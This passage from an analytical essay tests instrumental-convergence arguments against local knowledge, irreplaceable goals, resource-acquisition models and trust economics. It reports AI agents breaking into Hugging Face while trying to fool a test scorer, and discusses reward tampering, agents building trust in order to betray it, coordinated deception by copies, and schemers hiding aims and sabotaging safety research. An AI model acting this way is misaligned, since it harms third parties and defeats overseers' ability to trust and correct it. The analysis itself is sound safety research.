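A single factor underlying different abilities would be good evidence that they improve together, but not that they are equally strong. Every system might be much better at mathematics than at law. The factor could also appear because developers with larger budgets improve all their systems' skills at once, even if training in one skill did nothing for the others.

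Some evidence suggests that the benefits of AI tools vary by task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI tools helped inexperienced workers with writing and customer support, but worsened performance on tasks beyond the tools' abilities.

Benchmarks are also a limited guide to general usefulness because a typical question supplies the facts needed to answer it or relies on facts that anyone could look up. A system could answer thousands of such questions correctly and still not know which of a company's two customer databases to trust.

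### Tacit and local knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and he called this tacit knowledge. Most people, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot explain how. Tacit knowledge is hard to transfer because nobody can write it down in full, so an apprentice has to learn it by watching a master and practising.

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle for AI systems than it might seem. A program can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without being told the rules. With enough examples of a skill, a system may be able to learn it without an explanation and then pass it on by copying.

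The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could easily put what he knows into words, but it concerns particular ships in a particular week and is soon out of date. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all such knowledge, because it is scattered among so many people and keeps changing.

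A nurse who has worked on one ward for years can tell that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she knows which consultant answers the phone at night. A brilliant newcomer could not deduce the consultant's habits from general principles and would have to ask somebody or try calling.

Lazear thought this kind of local knowledge mattered little. He compared what professors know about their own universities with what they know about economics, and concluded that general knowledge was by far the larger part in almost every job. Even so, a lack of local knowledge can limit how useful general knowledge is. A doctor with 20 years of medical knowledge can still harm a patient by not knowing about an allergy.

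### More code than finished software

Software development is a good place to look for such bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of tool raised output about five to seven months after adoption.

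| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues also studied agents that work without supervision. Together, all the tools raised commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the unsupervised agents couldn't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent.

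Developers might adopt a new tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Adoption of one was followed by no lasting rise in commits, and adoption of the other by a 23 per cent rise, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the AI tools' effect.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss between stages to people, who still had to review the code and prepare it for release. When they fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results, σ was 0.25, so human effort was hard to replace. The newer agents raised the number of commits and pull requests far more than the same model predicted. They take this as a sign that AI is starting to do some of the later work itself, and expect the gap may narrow. The extra releases might not be worth much, however. More new applications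 appeared in app stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase.

Some of the human work that held up releases may have depended on local knowledge. Only an insider may know, for example, that a simple change would break an old customer's system. But Demirer, quoted in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, described some of the bottlenecks as technical and mechanical tasks. He expected that AI tools could resolve bottlenecks that didn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

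He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

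The company relied increasingly on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Yet the company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. Either many of the human reviews had added little, or losing them did harm that this crude measure misses, such as making code harder to maintain. People may also take longer to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

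The difference between old and new code bears more directly on local knowledge. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this gap if old code was full of quirks that only long-serving staff understood. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which AI tools may handle better, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

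### Developers who know their own projects

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

Local knowledge is a plausible explanation. Someone who has maintained a program for years may take longer to explain a problem to an AI tool and correct its output than to fix the problem alone. But the trial included no developers who were new to the projects, so it can't show whether familiarity was the cause.

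METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and for 47 new recruits they took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of METR's data, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time.

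These figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part at all. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the change. If local knowledge did cause the original slowdown, better tools seem to have at least partly overcome the problem within a year.

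### How quickly an AI system could learn local knowledge

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that local knowledge only delays a sufficiently capable system. Such a system could read all of a hospital's records in an afternoon, question the staff and watch them work. If software agents can swap memories, as Bostrom suggests, one copy could learn a ward's routines and pass them to all the others, whereas each new nurse has to learn them from the beginning.

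If an agent could learn local knowledge from the people who hold it, that knowledge would still be specific to a place but no longer to those people. A hospital ward's routines, for example, would be useless in another hospital, but the agent could retain them after the nurses had gone. If the agent spared people only for what they know, they would lose that protection as soon as it had learned enough from them.

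The reply is most convincing where people have already written down most of what matters, as in a software repository, and less convincing where the facts appear slowly. A farmer learns which fields flood in wet winters, which come at most once a year. A more intelligent agent might learn more from each winter, and could perhaps predict floods from a survey of the land, but it would still have to wait for the next winter. People may also refuse to tell an agent what they know, or tell it something false. And because local facts keep changing, an agent that got rid of the nurses would miss the changes they would have noticed, unless it could notice them itself.

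The software studies don't show how fast this learning happens. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output was about 1.5 times its original level three months after they adopted AI and twice its original level after nine months. But the developers were also learning to use the tools during those months, and the AI models were improving.

A better test would place an AI system in an organisation it had never encountered, with the same access as a new employee, and compare it with experienced staff. It would need two sets of tasks, one that requires inside knowledge and one that doesn't:

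local gap = staff's lead on inside tasks − staff's lead on other tasks

Suppose the staff score 80 on both sets of tasks, while the system scores 80 on the tasks that need no inside knowledge and 50 on those that do. The local gap is 30 points. If the system scores 65 on the inside-knowledge tasks after a month and the other scores haven't changed, it has closed half the gap. The organisation's records would have to be private, because the system might have learned public ones in training. Researchers would also have to use the same version of the system throughout, so they didn't mistake a model upgrade for local learning.

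They could repeat the test without letting the system question the staff, to see how much it had learned from people rather than documents. They could also change some of the routines halfway through and measure how long the system took to catch up. If the gap closed within days even without the staff's help, the staff's local knowledge would give an agent little reason to keep them. If the gap stopped closing at 10 points, or reopened whenever the routines changed, the agent would have a lasting reason to keep people who knew the place.

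## Goals fixed on one object or place

Some goals allow no substitute. An agent might value one manuscript, valley or person for its own sake and want only to keep it as it is. By contrast, an agent that keeps people only for their local knowledge can do without them once it finds that knowledge elsewhere.

A goal of this kind depends on one individual object or place. "Keep this manuscript safe" is an example, but "make sure the text survives" is not, because any accurate copy would do. Steel and energy can't produce another original, but Bostrom argued that an agent with such a goal could still want all the general resources it could get, because it could use them to protect what it valued.

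### Why a perfect copy isn't enough

Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* begins with a dog called Missy, whose wealthy owners backed a $2.3 million project to clone her. They knew the clone would not be Missy, but they hoped to love in it what they had loved in her. Some critics called the owners too sentimental, but Grau thought they were not sentimental enough. If their love could pass so easily to another dog with the same coat and temperament, perhaps they had never loved Missy herself.

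Grau tests the idea by imagining that a close friend leaves forever for another planet, where her life will go just as well, and an exact duplicate takes over her job and her place in your life. Most people would still feel that they had lost something. Grau uses the term "unique value" for the value people give to something when they would not accept even an exact duplicate in its place. This value doesn't depend on believing that duplicates are impossible, since someone could know that the duplicate was perfect and still want the friend back.

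An original differs from its copy in its past. Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* but not the copy. Friends matter to each other because of a history that only they share. Sometimes several objects have the right kind of past. One fan would accept any guitar that Jimi Hendrix played, while another wants only the one he played at Woodstock. An agent could not make a guitar that would satisfy either fan, however much wood and wire it had.

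The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. In a passage quoted by Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, he argued that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere vessel for beauty. The bias has limits. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expressed them as a condition for replacing an existing thing:

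value of the replacement − value of the existing thing > extra weight for the existing thing

If the extra weight is 3, a statue worth 10 should give way to one worth 14 but not to one worth 12.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a bias makes sense. Nebel objects that people have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, even if they could. Bader points out that the bias can protect mistakes. If somebody wrongly replaces the statue worth 10 with the one worth 12, the bias then favours the new statue, and the one worth 14 is no longer good enough to replace it. Similarly, an agent with the goal of keeping a valley "as it is" might protect a landslide that dammed the river the day before the goal was set.

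These disputes are about what people ought to value. Predicting what an agent will do requires only that the agent could have such a goal, and the orthogonality thesis implies that it could, however unreasonable the goal.

An agent that values only the original of something can't protect it by making copies. Suppose every copy of a text, including the original, has a 10 per cent chance of burning, and the fires are independent. An agent that cares only about the text can keep nine copies in nine cities, which cuts the chance of losing them all to one in a billion. An agent attached to the original still has a 10 per cent chance of losing it, however many copies it makes. To lower that chance it has to guard the original, which could take far more resources. An attachment to something irreplaceable can therefore increase an agent's demand for general resources.

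### Outside resources for a small region

Bostrom applied this argument to an agent that cares, for its own sake, only about one small region, such as its home planet. The argument has three premises:

1. Resources from outside the region can help inside it. The agent could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using what the region contains, and to build stronger defences around it.
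2. There is always some further improvement to make, although the improvements become steadily smaller.
3. The cost of acquiring more resources keeps falling as technology matures, because probes that copy themselves do most of the work.

He concluded that the agent might well go on acquiring resources indefinitely.

The first premise is weaker if the agent wants to keep the region as it is. An agent that wanted to fit as many happy lives as possible into a valley could always search for a better arrangement, whereas one that wanted the valley left alone would have nothing to arrange. It could use calculation to predict floods, fires and intruders, but beyond that the argument depends on the agent's need to defend the valley.

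The second premise is plausible for defence, since no wall makes an object perfectly safe. Whether the agent keeps improving its defences then depends on how much safety each improvement adds compared with the effort and resources it takes.

### How much defence is worth having

Let G be the resources that an agent spends on defending a manuscript, and suppose that:

chance of loss = 0.1 ÷ (1 + G)

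The chance is 10 per cent with no defence and 1 per cent with nine units. It keeps falling as G rises but never reaches zero, so another unit always helps. If resources were free, the agent would never stop gathering them.

Now suppose that each unit costs the agent as much as a 0.001 rise in the chance of losing the manuscript. The benefit of a little more defence, per unit, is 0.1 ÷ (1 + G)². The agent stops when the benefit has fallen to the cost:

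0.1 ÷ (1 + G)² = 0.001, so G = 9

Lower costs lead it to gather more:

| Cost per unit | G at which the agent stops | Remaining chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.0000001 | 999 | 0.01% |
| 0 | It never stops | Ever closer to zero |

The cost per unit has to fall a hundredfold for the agent to want about ten times as many units. It would want a billion units only if each cost about 10⁻¹⁹. The agent would therefore acquire resources without limit only if they were almost free.

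Bostrom's third premise was only that costs keep falling, which isn't always enough to keep an agent expanding indefinitely. Suppose the cost per unit is 0.001 ÷ (1 + G), which falls as the agent expands. The agent still stops at 99 units because the benefit falls faster than the cost. If the cost were 0.001 ÷ (1 + G)², it would fall as fast as the benefit and the agent would never stop.

His example of the self-reproducing probe is stronger than the general premise. After the first launch, the agent gains further resources with almost no effort, so its only decision is whether to launch. An agent that already has nine units of defence can lower the chance of loss by at most another 0.01, even with all the resources in the universe. It would launch the probe if the drawbacks of launching were smaller than that benefit, and afterwards it would have no reason to stop.

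If an agent cares only about a manuscript, gathering resources has a downside only when it uses up something that could have protected the manuscript or puts the manuscript in danger. The agent doesn't mind hard work, so it is easy to overestimate these downsides by thinking of human effort.

### Checking 32 paperclips

Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips can always find something else to check, but each check helps it less than the one before. How quickly this benefit shrinks matters a lot.

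Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has miscounted or made a faulty clip, and that each test has a 90 per cent chance of catching an existing error. The chance of an undetected error falls to 1 per cent after one test and 0.1 per cent after two. If the agent considers running a test as bad as a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, it stops after two, because a third would lower the chance of an undetected error by only 0.09 percentage points. If running a test were a thousandth as bad, the agent would stop after five. If defence became easier by a similar factor, the agent guarding the manuscript would want more than 30 times as much of it.

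The tests would have to be independent to work this well. If they all relied on the same faulty camera, repeating them would help very little. The agent might then build a different camera, or a laboratory for studying cameras. Either project could use many more resources than a second count, but the agent would still need a reason to think each new project was worth the resources. Bostrom assumed that the agent gave up nothing relevant by acquiring them.

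### An agent that guards its reward

People who try to give an agent a goal about a valley may end up with an agent that pursues something else. In reinforcement learning, software learns to act in ways that bring it a numerical reward. Suppose people send a high reward whenever the valley is in good condition, and leave the agent to work out what they are rewarding. The agent could hypothesize that they want the valley to be in good condition, or that only the sending of the reward matters.

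In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that no observation can refute the second hypothesis. An advanced agent would therefore have an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward, for example by taking over the computer that sends the reward.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

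This is close to Bostrom's argument about a small region, where the region is the computer that sends the reward. More energy could always make the agent's control of that computer slightly more secure, but an agent can have a strong incentive to seize one computer and no reason to take all the energy on Earth. If guarding the computer worked like guarding the manuscript, and each unit of energy cost 0.001, the agent would again stop at nine units. Tampering with the reward leads to unlimited acquisition only if extra energy is both useful and nearly free.

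Developers may also be able to remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, describe design principles intended to do this. Michael Cohen and colleagues discuss other approaches, such as making the agent care only about the near future or training it to imitate people, but have serious concerns about them.

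### Enemies, consent, satisfaction and delay

Gathering resources can endanger the thing the agent wants to protect. If an agent seized a country's power stations to guard a manuscript, millions of people who had never heard of the manuscript would have a reason to attack it. If each extra unit of resources angered enough people to raise the chance of loss by 0.001, the agent would stop at nine units even if gathering more took no effort. Bostrom allowed that even a superintelligence without rivals might avoid some technologies if it was unsure that it would remain stable, because those technologies could help a future rebellion.

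But the risk of making enemies restrains an agent only while people could harm what it values but probably wouldn't unless provoked. An agent that already saw people as a threat to the manuscript might decide that disabling them was the best defence.

A goal may cover how the agent keeps an object as well as whether the object survives. Building a steel dome over a valley changes the valley, and locking a woman in a bunker takes away the life she was leading. If the goal is to keep her as she is, including her freedom to come and go, many ways of making her safer would defeat it. A goal could also require the agent to get her consent, or to guard a manuscript only with its owner's permission.

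Conditions like these may limit what the agent does to the object but not what it does elsewhere. It could leave one valley untouched and strip the next one for materials. An agent that learned about consent from signed forms might also come to value the signature and get it by deception. Michael Cohen and colleagues describe the same problem for rewards.

G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things in general, which would protect more than attachment to one valley would. It would give an agent a reason not to destroy the next valley, or the homes in it, to make this one slightly safer, though the agent might still do so for a large enough gain. An agent attached only to this valley has no such reason, so caring about irreplaceable things protects people only if the agent cares about many such things, including theirs.

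Some goals may leave an agent satisfied. If it wanted only to keep the chance of losing the manuscript at or below 1 per cent, nine units of defence would be enough, and free energy would not improve on that. A child who wants a sandcastle to last until the tide comes in needs hardly any resources, and none afterwards. As in Bostrom's paperclip example, the agent might keep checking that the chance really was 1 per cent. This applies if it wants to be as certain as possible, but not if it only wants to keep its own best estimate at that level. Once satisfied, the agent would have no reason to avoid taking more, but the slightest drawback would stop it.

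Bostrom argued that discounting the future exponentially would not by itself give an agent a reason to stop expanding, even if the speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow. The agent would discount the resources it uses later as well as the benefits it gains later. If a probe uses one unit of resources and soon returns three, then a probe launched a century from now will also return three times what it uses, and discounting shrinks both amounts equally.

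This reply works if the agent benefits soon after it spends its resources, but an agent attached to one valley may have to wait a long time for distant resources to benefit the valley. A probe that travels 500 light years can't bring anything back for at least 1,000 years. If the agent gives each year 1 per cent less weight than the one before, a benefit 1,000 years away has about a 23,000th of its full weight, while the agent must spend resources on the probe now. Leaving the distant resources in place as an outer defence would not help much, because threats from that distance would also take centuries to arrive. Discounting can therefore keep such an agent from taking distant galaxies. It protects people who live near the valley much less, since the agent could use their resources almost at once.

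### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking an automatically scored test of hacking skill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test.

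METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the roughly 700 agents involved seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. They wrongly believed it would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool it.

The agents attacked an outside company because of their interest in one scorer, so an agent with a narrow aim won't necessarily confine itself to narrow means. This supports Bostrom's premise that outside resources can serve a goal about one small thing, but it isn't evidence that such agents acquire resources without limit. METR found that the agents were seeking information about a single test, which would be of little use for anything else, and did not find that they were stockpiling energy or money.

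The case also doesn't show what the agents valued for its own sake. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which would be strange if each agent cared only about its own score. METR's evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to examine more than a thousand very long records. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so nobody knows whether those agents would have stopped once they understood the scorer.

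## Trust and reputation

A family doctor needs her patients' trust, whereas an agent that guards a manuscript doesn't need anybody's good opinion. Trust is other people's expectation that an agent will act well even where they can't check or force it. Reputation is a belief about the agent's past conduct that many people share. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, defines the terms slightly differently. He says that people trust an agent when they expect it to do something, and that it has a reputation when they believe it to be something.

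Trust and reputation exist in other people's minds, so nobody can take them the way they could take a scanner. People can't trust on request either. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about states that nobody can reach just by trying, such as sleep or spontaneity. Trust is similar, so an agent can't buy a patient's confidence in her doctor. The money would give her no reason to think the doctor is honest.

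An agent can deliberately gain people's trust, as a new doctor might by keeping her patients' secrets for ten years. But to do so, it has to give them evidence that it deserves their trust, or something they mistake for evidence.

### Trust and compliance

Threats can make people do many of the things they would otherwise do out of trust, but only if someone can check whether they did them.

| What the agent needs | Would threats work? | Why |
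|---|---|---|
| Ore from a mine | Mostly | Anyone can weigh the ore |
| Patients who turn up for injections | Mostly | Staff can see who came |
| Nurses who report their own mistakes | Poorly | Often only the nurse knows |
| A friend's affection | No | A frightened friend can only pretend |

Better surveillance would extend what threats can achieve. An agent that recorded everything on a ward might catch most of the nurses' mistakes without relying on them to report any. It would still need people's trust to learn what they could keep to themselves, such as a symptom or a good idea.

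Threats also depend on a kind of reputation. One of Cabral's examples is a monopolist with a reputation for being tough on new competitors. Similarly, an agent that seized a mine might lose its neighbours' trust but convince them that it carries out its threats. If its goal requires only ore, the seizure may still benefit it overall.

### When honesty pays

Economists explain honest dealing by what a cheat would lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, cite work by Klein and Leffler (1981) and Shapiro (1983) as classical models of this kind. Suppose an agent earns π in every period in which people trust it. By cheating, it could gain an extra g now, but nobody would trust it again. If it gives each period a weight of δ relative to the one before, its future earnings from trust are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, and honesty pays when:

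δπ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9, so the agent stays honest unless it could gain more than 9 by cheating. Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance each period that trust stops mattering to the agent, perhaps because it has found a substitute. The weight on the next period falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the limit falls to 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.6.

In Cabral's version, a seller can spend e to make a product that works, which a buyer values at 1. The buyer can't tell beforehand whether it works. An honest seller earns 1 − e each time and a cheat saves e once, so the condition for honesty simplifies to δ ≥ e.

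The condition has to hold when the temptation to cheat is greatest, not just on average. Cabral shows this with a borrower whose investments pay well in some periods and badly in others. Running off with the loan is most attractive when the investment pays badly, so those periods determine whether a lender can safely lend the full amount. Similarly, an AI agent that cheats only for gains above 9 might pass up gains of 5 for years and then cheat the first time it could gain 12.

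An agent has less reason to protect its reputation when it knows the date its relationships will end. If each period of trust is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that expects only three more periods has 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, to lose. If other people also know the date, they have no reason to trust the agent in the final period, so it has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so in theory no one trusts the agent even at the start.

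A similar problem arises when sellers can easily change their names. A seller who can cheat and return under a new name loses nothing by cheating, and buyers who realise this won't pay for quality. Cabral's remedy is to make starting again expensive. For example, buyers might trust only sellers who have spent heavily on advertising or sold cheaply at first. The initial cost has to exceed e ÷ δ, which is about 0.44 if e is 0.4 and δ is 0.9.

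### Earning trust in order to spend it

So far g has been fixed, but people often entrust more to an agent with a better reputation. In Gatta and his co-authors' model, an agent's reputation attracts business, and a dishonest agent can steal some of the money it handles.

Suppose an agent charges a fee of 2 per cent on its clients' money and could steal all of it. With δ = 0.9, present and future fees are worth 20 per cent of the money it handles in each period. If it steals, it has to spend $50 on establishing a new identity. Ignoring what it could earn under the new name, its choice depends on how much clients give it:

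| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Gain from stealing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | −$40 |
| $60 | $12 | $10 |
| $100 | $20 | $50 |

The agent is honest while clients entrust it with less than $62.50 and robs them once they entrust it with more. Its clean record with small sums persuades them to hand over large ones. If the fee were 10 per cent, the agent would stay honest however much clients entrusted to it, because its fees would be worth as much as everything it could steal. Gatta and colleagues show that the temptation to steal can rise with reputation when the value an agent can steal grows faster than the value of staying in business.

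A deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats can also discourage theft. In the example, a deposit of 80 per cent of the money handled would cut the gain from stealing $100 to $20, which is no more than the agent would earn honestly, even if a new identity were free. But tying up money makes honest work less profitable.

Deposits matter for instrumental convergence because money is a general resource. An agent that can deposit enough to cover its clients' losses needs much less of a track record, so its need for trust gives it another reason to want money. A deposit works for clients who care only about getting their money back, but it gives less protection to a patient who wants her illness kept secret, since compensation wouldn't make it secret again.

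### Names that change hands

A reputation can pass to a new owner if the people who rely on it don't notice the change. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their record. Clients can't see when a name changes hands, so firms always trade names.

Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed in 90 per cent of jobs, and the rest succeed in 50 per cent. Clients pay $100 times the chance of success, so a seller with a new name gets $70. After one success, the chance that the seller is good rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent, and clients would pay $75.70. If clients know that one in five such names now belongs to a random new owner, but not which ones, they pay about $74.60. A buyer of the name, whether good or bad, therefore earns about $4.60 more on the next job than under a new name. If clients could see that this particular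 name had just changed hands, and knew nothing else about the buyer, they would pay $70 and the name would be worthless.

Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If clients could count on a good name having a good owner, they would pay its owner even more, and bad sellers would want the name too. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) presents a later model in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

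Filipovich (2000) found that trade in business names didn't improve outcomes in several model economies and could even worsen them. Such trade might be expected to keep owners honest near the end of their careers, since cheating would lower the price they could get for the name when they retired.

A reputation may sometimes keep its value even when clients know that it has changed hands. Patients who know that a practice has a new owner could reasonably stay if they think that only a doctor who meant to look after them would have paid so much for it. They couldn't reason this way about somebody who had taken the practice by force. But an agent that secretly took over a trusted firm's account could use the firm's reputation almost as well as the firm did, so τ would be close to 1 until somebody found out.

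### The case against seizing what depends on trust

The argument that specificity restrains an agent is at its most plausible for trust. It has three premises:

1. The agent's goal requires certain people to trust it.
2. Their trust depends on how they expect it to treat them.
3. If they saw it take things by force, they would expect it to treat them worse.

If these premises hold, taking things by force would set back the agent's own goal, even if nobody could punish it. The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people may keep trusting an agent that harms others. A bank can evict one family and keep the confidence of its depositors, who don't expect to be next. Likewise, an agent that needs the trust of a few people could rob many others if those few didn't mind or never heard about it.

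The agent may also behave well only until it has enough money or power to do without their trust, as Bostrom warned. The 20 per cent chance in the earlier calculation represents such an agent's hopes of becoming independent, which outsiders can't see. An agent with a limit of 9 and one with a limit of 2.6 will behave identically as long as neither can gain more than 2.6 by cheating. People could tell them apart by arranging a temptation worth 5, but only if the agent didn't suspect a test.

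Waiting has drawbacks, however. An agent that needs ten years of good conduct to win people's trust must treat them well for ten years, during which they may find other ways to protect themselves. Deceiving or persuading them would be quicker.

### How well AI systems persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI systems moved it.

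| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI system that had beaten them, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

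Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

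Some results are worrying for anyone who relies on people to spot deception. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones.

But most of the effect faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

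The experiments measured opinions and donations, not whether people would confide in an AI system or let it manage their savings. An agent might get a single vote or payment in 15 minutes, but if it needed patients to confide in it for years, it would have to keep persuading them while they compared what it told them with what it did.

Skill at persuasion looks fairly general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including a large one in which factual detail mattered much more than tailoring messages to the person, though another study found that tailoring helped considerably. If factual detail matters more, an agent can persuade strangers without first learning much about them, so it would need less of the local knowledge that might otherwise have given it a reason to keep people around.

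### One reputation for many copies

A reputation has to belong to somebody, and with AI systems it isn't obvious who. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AI agents, and one of the agents gains access to a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say how many there were. It is unclear whether the misbehaviour should be attributed to one copy, the model they all came from, or the company that trained it.

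According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent has no body to confine and no assets of its own, and agents created for part of a task often cease to exist once that part is done. If a copy will run for one more hour and cares only about its own results, δ, the weight it places on future payoffs, is close to zero, and concern for its reputation will not keep it honest.

Copies that share a reputation may have much more at stake. Suppose 1,000 copies each earn 1 per period from people's trust, δ is 0.9, and people stop trusting all of them if any one cheats. What happens then depends on what the copies care about:

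- If they all want the same thing, one copy's cheating costs them 9,000 altogether, so none of them would cheat for less.
- If each cares only about its own earnings, a copy will cheat for anything above 9 and leave the other 999 to bear most of the loss.
- If they want the same thing and all cheat at once, they lose 9,000 but collect 1,000 separate gains. The limit is back to 9 per copy.

A shared reputation therefore protects well against one dishonest copy acting alone, but no better than an individual reputation against a coordinated betrayal. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that coordination on this scale is possible.

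The developer's reputation lasts longer than any copy's. A company with a valuable brand has good reason to prevent its models from cheating, but protecting the brand may not be among the models' goals. The company can also put a new model behind a familiar name, so that users rely on a record that a different system earned. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that fraudsters could clone agents or swap the models behind them to escape a bad reputation. It proposes an identity that combines fingerprints of an agent's model and behaviour with a record of who is liable for the agent. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that methods of identifying agents, including single instances of a model, were too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale.

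*How to Count AIs* suggests that AI agents should act through companies run by the agents and owned by identified people. Each company would sign its actions with a digital certificate, so it could build a track record under one name even as individual agents came and went. Customers might not notice if agents with different goals took over the certificate, which would bring back the problem that Tadelis described. The proposal relies on the agents in charge to guard against a takeover, since they would lose the company's resources if one happened.

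Even a secure identity wouldn't make an agent's reputation useful for every task. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents should have separate reputations for separate tasks, because an agent that reviews code well may write poor fiction. Each reputation would then be specific to a task as well as to the agent that holds it.

### Promises between people and AI systems

An AI agent that wants something from people could offer them a deal, but each side would have to believe the other's promises. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AI systems that hide their real aims from their developers but are too weak to take control. A developer might promise such a system money, held by a foundation that would spend it on the system's aims. In return, the system would reveal that its aims differ from the developer's and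 stop sabotaging safety research.

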